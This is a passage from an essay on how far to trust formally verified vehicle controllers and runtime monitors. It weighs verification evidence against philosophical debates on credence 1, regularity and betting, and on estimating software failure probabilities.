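In another experiment, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5%, a disturbance the model did not allow for. The theorem no longer applied, but after the same amount of training, JSC crashed from only five starting states, compared with 10,561 for ordinary learning. Fulton and Platzer then tried a version that rewarded the controller for returning to conditions the model describes. When the probability of a disturbance was 50%, this version reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34.

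A controller could also start with several candidate models, as in Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Each model has its own safety proof, and the controller allows only actions that are safe under all of them. The controller drops any model that an observation contradicts, which usually leaves more actions to choose from. Designers create the candidates with "verification-preserving model updates". One such update adds a disturbance to the equations of motion, widens the controller's safety margin to match and amends the proof.

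Suppose the braking car has separate models for dry roads (deceleration of 5 to 8 m/s²), wet roads (4 to 5 m/s²) and ice (1 to 2 m/s²). To keep its 3 m margin under all three, it has to brake at 205 m. If a brief test of the brakes measures 6 m/s², the car can drop the models for wet roads and ice and wait until 45 m. A version of the algorithm favours such informative actions, provided they are safe under every remaining model. If every state offers such an action that would show that a particular model is wrong, the probability that the controller has dropped that model approaches 1 over time.

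The safety theorem requires one of the original candidates to be accurate. If the road is dry at first and wet later, none of the three models describes it, and the car has already dropped the model it needs once the road is wet. Fulton and Platzer partly address this in a variant that restores the full set whenever the controller begins a new subtask. Observations may also rule out every candidate. In the published algorithm, the set is then empty, so every action counts as safe under all remaining models and the controller is as unrestricted as in JSC.

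The method worked well when the set did contain an accurate model. In a cruise-control simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. Over 1,000 training episodes, the new method had no crashes, while JSC had 204. The implementation was a research prototype, and the researchers had translated the monitors into Python by hand.

### Imperfect sensors and degrees of confidence

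All these monitors rely on sensors. Suppose the car's distance sensor always reads 4 m too high. The network then brakes at a true gap of 41 m, but the car needs 42 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The monitor never raises an alarm, because it compares each distance with the next and the constant error cancels out. A sensor that overstated every distance by 10% would be easier to catch, since the measured gap would shrink faster than the car was moving.

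Random errors in the speed readings delay detection. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 m/s, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 0.2 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to tolerate a measured slowdown 0.2 m/s smaller than the model requires. But on the wet road, the measured slowdown may also be 0.2 m/s larger than the true one. The monitor is therefore guaranteed to distinguish 4 m/s² from 5 m/s² only after 0.4 s, during which the car travels almost 8 m.

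When the evidence is this unclear, a probability may be more useful than a yes or no. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) prove that a system is safe under explicit assumptions. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that estimates the probability that the assumption holds, given the observations so far. They combine these estimates, for example by multiplying them.

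Such an estimate is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that an assumption holds on about 90% of the occasions when its monitor outputs 0.9. The researchers adjust each monitor on recorded data to improve its calibration. For safety, overconfidence matters more than excessive caution. The proof shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as probable as the assumptions. If a monitor's output never exceeds the probability that the assumptions hold, it never exceeds the probability of safety either.

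The team tested the method on a simulated car that had to climb a hill and an underwater vehicle that had to follow a pipeline. For each vehicle, one monitor assessed whether the vehicle's state was within the verified range, and another assessed whether its measurements fitted the model. The table compares the monitors' outputs with how often the vehicles were actually safe. A negative overstatement means the monitor was too cautious throughout.

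| Monitor | Car: average error | Car: largest overstatement | Underwater vehicle: average error | Underwater vehicle: largest overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
| Measurements only | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| Product of both | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| Product squared | 0.213 | 0.175 | 0.239 | −0.044 |
| Logistic regression on both | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

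Combining the monitors clearly helped for the car. For the underwater vehicle, the product was barely better on average than the state monitor alone, though its largest overstatement was smaller. Squaring the product removed the overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but more than doubled the average error. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did best overall, but it requires data in which both monitors and both assumptions appear together.

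An average error of about 0.1 is small enough for deciding when a vehicle should slow down or ask for help, but far too large for a bet at a million to one. Ruchkin and colleagues also measured calibration by grouping the outputs into ten equal ranges, so all outputs from 0.9 to 1 fell into the same group. A test like this can't show whether an output of 0.999999 should be trusted more than one of 0.95.

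In the more recent *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch describes monitors that measure how close an action comes to violating the safety condition, not just whether it does. If these margins are smaller on the road than they were in the simulator, the car may be in conditions its designers did not foresee. A monitor could detect this before any single check fails, which would help reduce late alarms. Mitsch presents this as an open challenge.

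The timing of the evidence also matters to a bettor. The ModelPlex theorem guarantees that a run has been safe so far if every check has passed, but by the time the car passes its last check, it has stopped and the bet is settled. Someone who bets before the trip benefits from the monitor only if it would detect a false premise early enough for a fallback to work. The test at 60 m greatly reduces the risk from a road that is wet all the way to the obstacle, but not the risk from oil at 40 m or a distance sensor that reads 4 m too high.

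## What a credence of one means and which bets it requires

A bettor who has examined the proof, the chip, the road and the monitor has to turn that evidence into a credence. If the result is 0.999999, rounding it up to 1 changes which bets are worth taking and what the bettor can learn afterwards.

### Measuring belief with bets

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently proposed measuring a person's degree of belief by the bets the person would accept. Suppose someone with credence p that a car will be safe can risk a sum S to win a sum w. The bet is worth taking when the average gain exceeds the average loss:

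p·w > (1 − p)·S, that is, when S < w·p/(1 − p).

| Credence that the car is safe | Risk worth taking to win $1 |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | Anything below $99 |
| 0.9999 | Anything below $9,999 |
| 0.999999 | Anything below $999,999 |
| 1 | Any sum |

In the last row, (1 − p)·S is zero for every S, so the prospect of losing has no weight.

De Finetti asked people to name a price for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, and let an opponent decide whether they had to buy or sell the ticket at that price. The price they name is their credence in the claim. Someone with a credence of one that the car is safe prices the ticket at $1. They may then have to buy it, in which case they could lose the dollar but couldn't gain anything.

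Ramsey also gave an example without a bookmaker. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, a traveller at a crossroads thinks one road is probably right and sees someone across the fields who would know. The more confident the traveller is, the less far they will walk to ask. If taking the right road instead of the wrong one is worth 100 units, and the traveller would give up at most one unit to ask, their credence is 0.99. A traveller with a credence of 1 would not walk any distance to ask.

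By the same reasoning, someone with a credence of 1 that a car is safe would pay nothing for a second verifier, a brake test or a runtime monitor, except perhaps to convince other people. Engineers who say they are certain but still want the brake test have a credence below 1 on this measure, however sure they feel. Ramsey himself moved away from feelings in a 1929 note, *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaces his earlier psychological reading of credence with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

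### What later evidence can change

The standard rule for learning is conditioning. After learning B, a person's new credence in A is their old credence in A given B, which the usual formula defines as

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

If P(A) is 1, then "not A" has probability 0, and so does "B and not A" for any B. If P(B) is positive, then P(not A | B) is 0 divided by P(B), which is 0, so A keeps its credence of 1 however strongly B seems to count against it.

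Suppose two people ask whether a car's brakes can deliver 5 m/s². One has a credence of 0.999999 that they can, and the other has a credence of 1. A sensor reports a weak deceleration on 99% of trips if the brakes are bad and on 0.1% if they are good, so each weak reading multiplies the odds of bad brakes by 990. If the readings are independent, the first person's credence in bad brakes rises to about 0.001 after one weak reading, 0.5 after two and 0.999 after three. The second person's odds start at zero, so multiplying them by 990 leaves them at zero. After three weak readings, this person is still certain that the brakes are good and must conclude that the sensor was wrong three times in a row, which had a probability of one in a billion.

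Some philosophers reject the formula. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, argues that it is not an adequate analysis of conditional probability, partly because it gives no answer when P(B) is 0. Karl Popper's alternative treats P(A | B) as basic instead of defining it by a ratio, so it can have a value when P(B) is 0. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, uses this to show that a person can come to believe something they gave credence 0, provided that what they learn also had credence 0.

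Popper's rule lets someone revise a credence of 1 only when what they learn had credence 0. Someone with a credence of 1 that a car will never crash gave credence 0 to a crash, so they can change their mind if they learn of the crash itself. But a newspaper report or a video of a crash had a positive probability, because newspapers make mistakes and videos can be fake. Conditioning on either leaves the credence at 1.

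### Regularity

Regularity is the principle that only impossible claims get credence 0 and only necessary ones get credence 1. Tang's *Regularity Reformulated* reviews three reasons for accepting it. One is that credences ought to reflect the strength of the evidence, and the evidence for a claim that might be false is never incontrovertible. Another is that a credence of 1 is dogmatic, because conditioning can't lower it. David Lewis held that any reasonable starting point for learning must be regular, and he compared a lack of regularity to "a firm resolve to never change your mind".

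The remaining reason concerns bets. Abner Shimony and John Kemeny argued in 1955 that a rational person should never accept a set of bets on which they might lose and can't win. A person with a credence of 1 in the car's safety appears to do this, because they consider it fair to win nothing if the car is safe and lose $1,000 if it crashes.

Credences can violate regularity even when none of them is 0 or 1. In an example adapted from *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018), a man has credence 0.5 that the road is dry, and also 0.5 that the road is dry and the brakes are good. Together, these leave no probability for bad brakes on a dry road. He sells for £5 a bet that pays £10 if the road is dry, and buys for £5 a bet that pays £10 if the road is dry and the brakes are good. If the road is dry and the brakes are bad, he loses £10. Otherwise he breaks even. The post gives a general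 theorem that anyone whose credences can't be extended to a regular probability function is open to bets that can lose them money but can't make them any.

People who reason about proofs can easily make the same mistake. Someone who has credence 0.9999 that the premises of the braking theorem hold, and the same credence that the premises hold and the car runs the controller in the model, is implicitly certain that if the premises hold, the car does not have the wrong software installed.

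Tang shows that supporters of regularity mean different things by "impossible", which is where the case against it begins. Shimony allows credence 1 only in logical truths, so a person is not allowed to be certain that they exist, or that they are experiencing blackness while they are experiencing it. Robert Stalnaker counts as possible only what a person's knowledge leaves open, so anyone who knows that no asteroid collided with Earth in 400 BCE may give that claim credence 1. Most supporters of regularity would not want to allow that much. Shimony's version prohibits certainty that a car's brakes are good, while Stalnaker's allows it to anyone who knows that they are, and the dispute is then about what it takes to know that.

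A second difficulty comes from infinite precision. Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and consider the vertical line that divides the board exactly in half. The line lies inside a strip one-tenth as wide as the board, so the probability that the centre of the dart lands on it is at most 1/10. It also lies inside a strip one-millionth as wide as the board, and the same reasoning applies to every narrower strip. No positive real number is small enough to be the probability of hitting the line, yet the dart could hit it.

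Lewis and Brian Skyrms replied that credences can be infinitesimal. The hyperreal numbers include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Timothy Williamson's 2007 paper, *How probable is an infinite sequence of heads?*, argues that regularity fails even with infinitesimal credences. Let x be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every one of infinitely many tosses, and y the probability that it does so from the second toss onwards. Since the first toss must also be heads, x = y/2. Suppose someone starts tossing a second fair coin at the same time as the first coin's second toss. The probability that the second coin always lands heads should equal y, because its tosses match the first coin's remaining tosses one for one. It should also equal x, because the two coins' sequences differ only in when they start. So x = y, which means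 x = x/2, and the only solution is zero, even among the hyperreals.

Critics deny that heads on every toss has to be as probable as heads from the second toss onwards, since the first event is only part of the second. Howson (2019), in *A better way of framing Williamson's coin-tossing argument*, restates the argument without the disputed comparison and concludes that it still fails. Easwaran instead objects to hyperreal credences because they make distinctions that ordinary credences don't.

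For someone deciding whether to bet that a car won't crash, this dispute matters less than it seems. Suppose a supporter of Lewis has an infinitesimal credence ε in a crash, and would lose a finite sum S if the car crashed and win one cent if it didn't. The average loss, εS, is infinitesimal however large S is, so it is smaller than the average gain. This person satisfies regularity but should still risk any finite sum to win a cent.

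Easwaran's defence of credence 1 has the same limit. He agrees that a bet with a possible loss and no possible gain is bad, but points out that its expected value for someone with a credence of 1 is exactly zero, the same as not betting. Expected value therefore doesn't settle whether to bet, and the person may refuse because they could lose and can't gain. But adding a prize of one cent raises the expected value to one cent at any stake, and Easwaran's premises count every bet with a positive expected value as favourable.

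To limit the bet, a person needs a doubt of ordinary size, such as one in a billion. The dart example shows that some possibilities should get a lower probability than that, but the argument depends on ever narrower strips. No similar argument shows that the probability of weak brakes is below every positive number. A fleet's records might show one weak stop in 10,000 trips. More records would make that figure more accurate, but there is no reason to expect it to shrink to zero. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that infinite coin tosses don't come up in scientific practice. For the zero-probability cases that do, he recommends choosing an ordinary probability measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

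### Certainty about theorems

The probability axioms require credence 1 in every logical truth, because they assign probability 1 to the set of all possibilities and a logical truth holds in all of them. If we count mathematics as logic in a broad sense, the braking theorem is a logical truth when stated with all its premises. A perfectly coherent person would therefore have had credence 1 in it before anybody ran a verifier.

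The axioms don't determine how confident someone who is certain of the braking theorem should be in its premises. De Finetti read P(A | B) as the price of a bet on A that is called off if B is false. Someone certain of the theorem could accept a bet on the car's safety at any odds if a wet road, a faulty sensor or any other failed premise cancelled it. Without that condition, they could lose the bet because a premise failed, so certainty about the theorem alone would not justify accepting any odds.

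Even the bet with the clause requires certainty about the theorem, which the axioms prescribe but real people don't have. The axioms allow only two credences in a mathematical claim, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A bettor who thinks there is one chance in a billion that a verifier has reported a false theorem is therefore incoherent. If the theorem is true, a ticket on it is certain to pay out, but this bettor would sell the ticket for slightly less than its full value. To exploit the mistake, a buyer would have to know that the theorem is true, but may have no better evidence than the same verifier's report.

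David Hume described the position of a limited reasoner in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He wrote that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but people apply them with fallible faculties and sometimes make mistakes. A mathematician's confidence in a new proof therefore grows with each rereading and with the approval of friends, and is greatest when the learned world accepts it. The Riemann proof gained credibility in much the same way, except that proof checkers filled most of the role Hume gave to friends.

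Hume then argued, less convincingly, that confidence should fall further because any estimate of one's own reliability is also fallible. He applied the same reasoning to that second judgement, and to each one after it, until no confidence was left. But doubt about an estimate doesn't always lower it. Suppose a bettor thinks a checker wrongly accepts one false proof in 1,000, then decides that the true figure is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in 1,000. The average is still one in 1,000. The regress therefore fails, but Hume's first point is still right that confidence in a proof can't reasonably exceed confidence that whoever or whatever checked it made no relevant mistake.

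The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory of credence, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), Ian Hacking responded by changing what counts as possible. On his account, a claim is possible for a person unless the person knows it to be false, and someone can know both "A" and "if A then B" without knowing B, because they may not yet have inferred B from them. A credence of 0.1 that the digit is 7 is then reasonable until somebody does the computation.

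*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, gives an algorithm for such a reasoner. It treats credences in mathematical statements as market prices, which it updates while a separate process keeps publishing theorems. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. *Logical Induction* proves that the price of every provable statement approaches 1, and that for suitable sequences of theorems the prices approach 1 without waiting for the proofs. If digits of π look random to all these traders, statements about those digits get prices close to the digits' long-run frequencies. If a statement can be neither proved nor disproved, its price settles strictly between 0 and 1.

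These results concern the long run. They don't fix a theorem's price on a given day, so a bettor can't use them to set today's credence in the braking theorem. The algorithm also assumes that the process publishing theorems never makes a mistake. Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore describe a reasoner who hasn't finished thinking, as Savage and Hacking did. Hume worried about a reasoner whose checking may have gone wrong, a danger the kernel bugs of 2026 also exposed.

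### Certainty that can change

Several philosophers nevertheless defend a credence of 1 in ordinary claims that could be false. In *Belief and certainty*, Dodd (2016) argues that believing something requires having a credence of 1 in it. Someone who believes that the brakes work represents them as working, without allowing for the possibility that they don't. A credence above 0 that they don't work would allow for that possibility, so the believer must have a credence of 1 that they do. If Dodd is right, either we should accept some very surprising bets or we believe far less than we think.

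Isaac Levi's *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980) develops a theory in which such certainty is compatible with an open mind. A person's full beliefs all have credence 1 and set the standard for what is seriously possible. The person can still give one up, for example after an observation that contradicts it or to give a rival theory a fair hearing. To do so, the person withdraws the belief and then reasons from what is left, which is a different kind of change from conditioning.

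Levi's theory answers the charge of dogmatism, because a manufacturer who fully believes that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² can still withdraw the belief if it measures 4 m/s² next week. But being able to withdraw the belief later doesn't make a bet on it any less acceptable today. While the manufacturer holds the belief, losing is not a serious possibility, so a prize of one cent justifies any stake. By this standard, a manufacturer who refuses the bet doesn't fully believe in the brakes.

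Roger Clarke's solution in *Belief Is Credence One (In Context)* is to let credence depend on context. On his view, outright belief is credence 1, but a person's credence in the same claim can be 1 in one context and lower in another, even if they have learned nothing new. An engineer planning the drive home takes for granted that the brakes work and has credence 1 that they do. When asked to risk a house to win a dollar on the brakes working, the same engineer considers worn brakes and wet roads, and the credence falls. Greco's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1* also defends certainty that is relative to context.

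This avoids the unlimited bet because the person no longer has a credence of 1 when they have to decide. It also fits how engineers talk. During a design review, "the controller is verified safe" is certain because everyone takes the premises for granted, and the probability of safety given those premises is 1. But because this certainty depends on taking the premises for granted, it can't settle whether to bet on the deployed car. The bettor needs the credence that applies when the premises are treated as possibly false. Clarke's theory explains why that credence is lower but doesn't give a figure.

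Williamson separates probability from betting altogether. In *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), he identifies a person's evidence with everything the person knows. He measures a claim's probability on this evidence, so anything a person knows has a probability of 1 for that person. This probability can fall, because people can stop knowing things. In one of his examples, someone puts one red and one black ball into an empty bag, then repeatedly draws a ball and replaces it. At first, the person knows what is in the bag. If the first 10,000 draws are all red, the person should start to doubt their memory and no longer knows what the bag contains.

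According to Easwaran, Williamson used a version of the unlimited bet in which a person with a credence of 1 should accept, for a penny, a bet that leads to their torture if they are wrong. Williamson doesn't define evidential probability by willingness to bet, so his definition doesn't require any bet. In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, Williamson (2020) adds that "degree of belief" can mean more than one thing.

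But if a rational person should choose whatever has the highest expected value on their evidence, then an engineer who knows that the brakes are good should accept the torture bet. One response is that knowledge depends on what is at stake, so the engineer knows about the brakes on the drive home but not when facing torture. This resembles Clarke's solution, except that the engineer loses knowledge rather than a credence of one. Another response is that evidential probability doesn't determine which bets to accept, so an evidential probability of 1 could be entirely justified without giving a bettor any guidance on which odds to accept.

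### Large stakes and suspicious offers

Perhaps betting is a flawed measure of credence, and refusing to risk a house for a dollar is weak evidence of how confident someone is. Ramsey thought the method fundamentally sound but inexact, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy or dislike gambling. He added that offering a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure.

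Utility, the value a person places on an outcome, is a better measure of stakes than money. Suppose a woman with $100,000 has a credence of 0.999999 that a car is safe, and her utility is the logarithm of her wealth, so that every halving of her wealth is equally bad. If she bets everything she owns to win $1 on the car being safe, her expected gain in dollars is positive. But her utility falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero, so the bet raises her expected utility only if she risks less than about $99,995.46. People whose dislike of losses increases more steeply would risk much less.

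This no longer helps when the credence is exactly 1, because expected utility multiplies the badness of each outcome by its probability, and zero times any finite loss is zero. A person who feared torture a billion times more than losing a house would still have to accept the penny. Easwaran therefore suggests that people evaluate bets with extremely large payoffs partly by means other than expected utility, and that we should judge the consequences of credence 1 by bets with moderate losses and tiny gains, which seem much less absurd. He may be right about what credence means, but on his view a credence of 1 no longer commits a person to betting at any odds.

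The offer of a bet can also be evidence about its outcome. Suppose a bettor has a credence of one in a million that a car will crash, and a stranger offers to bet $1 on a crash against the bettor's $900,000. The bettor thinks that someone who had arranged a crash would certainly make this offer, and that anyone else would make it with a probability of one in 1,000. If crashes happen only when someone arranges them, the offer makes a crash about 1,000 times more likely, and the most the bettor should risk to win the dollar falls from almost $1 million to about $1,000. Declining is therefore consistent with having had a credence of 0.999999 in no crash before the offer. But a credence of 1 stays at 1 after conditioning on any event with positive probability, including the offer. Someone with that credence would have to accept the stranger's terms, even after seeing oil on the road.

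De Finetti recognised both difficulties. In notes to the 1964 English translation of his main paper on the subject, he explained that he had avoided the problem of utility by considering only small stakes, and he acknowledged that an opponent might have better information. In later work, he preferred to measure credence by penalties. A person states a probability p, and the penalty is (1 − p)² if the claim is true or p² if it is false. The person minimises the expected penalty by stating their actual credence. No opponent chooses a side, and the penalty is never more than one unit.

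This rule barely distinguishes certainty from near-certainty. A person whose credence is 0.999999 but who states 1 increases their expected penalty by only (0.000001)², or one trillionth. Another common rule gives a penalty of −ln p if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. It also rewards honesty, but stating 1 for a false claim brings an infinite penalty, so anyone with the slightest real doubt has a strong reason to state a number below 1.

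## Putting a probability on the violation of a proved property

A bettor who admits that the braking car might crash still has to decide how likely a crash is. Some engineers think this question makes no sense for software. They argue that a program always does the same thing when it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs, so it either has a fault or it doesn't, and a proof that it has none leaves no probability to estimate.

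### Whether software can have a failure rate

Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, defend this position. Metal corrodes and cracks, so engineers can measure how often a part breaks and predict how often similar parts will. Software doesn't wear out, and Daniels and Tudor think its reliability can honestly be stated only as 1 or 0. Tudor (2020), in the mailing-list post *What do we know about software reliability?*, called it "a nonsense" to treat software as if it failed the way hardware does. Tudor has a commercial interest in formal verification, since his company makes a tool for it.

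Civil aviation takes a similar but more cautious line. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, sorts programs into levels by how much harm a failure could do, and requires more checking at higher levels. It warns that meeting a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". It also offers no guidance on formulas that predict reliability from features of the code or its development, because its drafters had no confidence in the results. Nobody can therefore infer a failure rate from a certificate, though the software may still have one.

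Daniels and Tudor give two examples of how statistics can mislead. In one, a program adds 1 to a counter every time it runs, and fails when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. Someone who had watched 65,535 successful runs would be very confident that the next one would succeed, but it is certain to fail. In the other, a program can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and failed the next day.

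Nancy Leveson and David Parnas, both critics of careless claims about software, don't clearly belong on this side. Leveson is mainly concerned with requirements, and Daniels and Tudor describe an accident that supports her. In Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway, partly because its software delayed the spoilers and thrust reversers until both main landing-gear struts registered weight. The requirements specified exactly that, so a proof that the software met them would have succeeded. In a 1986 experiment by Leveson and John Knight, programmers independently wrote versions of the same program, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. This is a reason not to multiply failure probabilities as if the failures were independent, but it doesn't count against assigning those probabilities. Parnas spent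 much of his career arguing for precise specifications, but in 1990 he and two colleagues also recommended random testing to estimate how reliable a safety-critical program is.

The standard reply to the determinists is that the uncertainty comes from the inputs. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* explains that nobody knows when a program will next receive an input that triggers a fault, and therefore when it will next fail. Suppose a faulty version of the braking controller ignores the obstacle whenever the measured speed is between 13.00 and 13.01 m/s, and one approach in 1,000 produces such a reading. The program is deterministic, yet its probability of failing on a randomly chosen approach is 1/1,000. On roads with a different speed limit, the same program would have a different failure probability.

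Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers the example of the counter. Anyone who gives a program a constant probability of failure must first define a trial, including its starting state. For example, a trial of a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor starts with the device's memory cleared and a danger signal arriving, and ends when the device shuts the reactor down or fails to. If the operators clear the memory before every trial, no counter can carry a fault from one trial to the next.

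Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, call the leap-year example a textbook mistake, because four years without a 29 February are not a proper sample of the dates on which the program will run. They accept that trials aren't always independent. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a reactor's protection system, which may have to act only once a year, but less so for a car that meets the same queue of traffic every ten seconds. Statisticians have more general models for such cases.

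They also point out that Daniels and Tudor rely on statistics themselves. Daniels and Tudor's main evidence for the aviation standard is that in nearly 30 years, no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the standard failed to implement its requirements. That is an unquantified statistical inference from past flights to future ones.

A particular program, running on a given range of inputs, either can fail or can't, as the determinists say, but a bettor doesn't know which. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) speak of "the inevitability of uncertainty" about safety claims, and a credence can describe ignorance of a settled fact, such as the value of a remote digit of π. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, distinguish this epistemic uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce, from aleatory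 uncertainty about what will happen on a given occasion, such as how fast the car will be travelling. If the braking theorem applies to the car, no speed or gap the theorem covers can lead to a crash, so a bettor's only remaining doubt is whether it applies.

### Probabilities inside a theorem

Other theorems include aleatory uncertainty in the property they prove. The first section described a certificate that puts an upper bound on the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) extends it to systems that must also reach a target. The extended certificate shows that, under random disturbances with a specified probability distribution, the system reaches the target and avoids the unsafe states on the way with a probability of at least p.

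As before, the certificate is a non-negative function V of the state that starts at 1 or less and is at least 1/(1 − p) at every unsafe state. Until the system reaches the target or V reaches 1/(1 − p), V must fall on average by at least some fixed amount ε > 0 at each step. A random quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value is called a supermartingale. If it is also never negative and starts at V₀, then for any level λ > 0,

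P(V ever reaches λ) ≤ V₀/λ.

A gambler who enters a casino with £1 illustrates why. None of the games favours the gambler, who can't borrow and plans to stop on reaching £100. On average, the gambler can't leave with more than £1. But if more than one gambler in 100 reached £100, their money alone would bring the average above £1. So the probability of reaching £100 is at most 1/100. Setting λ to 1/(1 − p) in the inequality gives a probability of at most 1 − p that the system enters an unsafe state. Because V must keep falling by at least ε on average, the system can't avoid both outcomes forever, so it reaches the target first with a probability of at least p.

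Suppose a car has drifted one step from the centre of its lane, and it leaves the lane if it gets four steps away. Every second, the controller brings it one step closer to the centre with a probability of 0.9, and a gust pushes it one step further out with a probability of 0.1. For a car x steps out, let V = 8^(x − 1), so V is 1 at the start and 512 at the edge of the lane. A step inwards divides V by 8 and a step outwards multiplies it by 8, so its average next value is

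0.9 × V/8 + 0.1 × 8V = 0.9125V.

Since V falls on average, the probability that the car leaves the lane before it gets back to the centre is at most 1/512, or about 0.002. This case is simple enough that we can also calculate the exact probability, which is 1/820.

If the real gusts push the car outwards with a probability of 0.2, the exact probability of leaving the lane rises to 1/85, about six times the certified maximum of 0.002. The theorem is still true, but it applies to weaker gusts. A bettor therefore can't use 0.002 as a credence about the real car without considering whether the wind fits the model. Someone who puts the probability of a mismatch at 0.01 can conclude only that the probability of leaving the lane is at most 0.002 + 0.01 = 0.012, because the certificate doesn't limit that probability if the model is wrong.

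Žikelić and colleagues can't use this method to prove that a system avoids an unsafe region with probability 1, because 1/(1 − p) has no finite value when p is 1. They can prove that a system reaches its target with probability 1 if no states are unsafe. In the lane example, the road would have to be so wide that the car can't leave it. An endless series of outward gusts is still possible in the model but has probability zero, which is the kind of case that poses a problem for regularity.

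A proved probability of 1 also depends on the assumed distribution. If the real gusts push the car outwards with probability 0.6, a car that starts one step out has only a 2/3 probability of ever returning to the centre.

### Doubts about the argument itself

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss the same problem for global catastrophes. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the figure is really the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the expert may have made a mistake in the calculation. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

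P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose the calculated probability of the disaster is one in a billion, but there is one chance in 1,000 that the argument is flawed, and in that case the probability is one in 100. The possibility of a flawed argument then contributes one in 100,000 to P(X), 10,000 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would barely change P(X). Ord and colleagues used estimates of the risk from the Large Hadron Collider as their test case.

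If a safety proof contains no probabilities and the argument from the theorem to the car is sound, the probability of a crash is zero. The overall probability of a crash is therefore the probability that the argument is unsound multiplied by the probability of a crash if it is unsound.

To get a number for the braking car, a bettor can assign a doubt to each of the three links between the theorem and the road. The figures here are invented, although their order reflects the evidence in earlier sections. Suppose the probability is 0.0001 that the theorem is false, 0.001 that the car doesn't run the modelled controller, and 0.01 that the world doesn't meet the premises on a given trip. The probability that at least one link is broken is then at most

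0.0001 + 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.0111.

This bound holds whether or not the doubts are independent. Adding them double-counts any case in which two links fail together, so the sum can be too high but never too low. The exact figure would be about 0.01109 if the doubts were independent and 0.01 if they overlapped as much as possible.

If every broken link caused a crash, the probability of safety would be at least 0.9889. The bettor could then risk up to about $89 to win $1, since 0.9889/0.0111 is about 89. The table shows how these odds change as the doubts change.

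| Doubt about proof | Doubt about implementation | Doubt about environment | Sum of doubts | Odds it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0111 | 89 to 1 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0110 | 90 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 98 to 1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0021 | 475 to 1 |

With these inputs, better evidence about the road would improve the odds far more than a perfect proof checker would.

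A broken link often does no harm, as when the road is wet but the trip has no obstacles. If only one break in ten causes a crash, the probability of a crash is at most 0.00111, and the bettor can offer about 900 to 1. But the bettor also needs evidence for the one-in-ten figure. If an opponent has chosen the conditions, the fraction could be close to one.

The number of trips a bet covers also matters. A false theorem or the wrong software would affect every trip, so the probability of either doesn't grow with the number of trips. But the weather can change between trips. If each trip has an independent probability of 0.01 of breaking a premise about the environment, the probability of at least one break in 100 trips is about 0.63. Someone who would bet at 89 to 1 on a single trip might not accept even odds on a hundred, unless they had good evidence that most breaks are harmless.

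### The probability of perfection

Littlewood and Rushby ask how probable it is that a component is perfect, rather than how often it fails. A perfect component has no fault that could cause a critical failure, however long it runs. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against written requirements, which may be wrong. For the same reason, a valid proof is evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it.

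The idea grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so a claim of perfection was at least conceivable.

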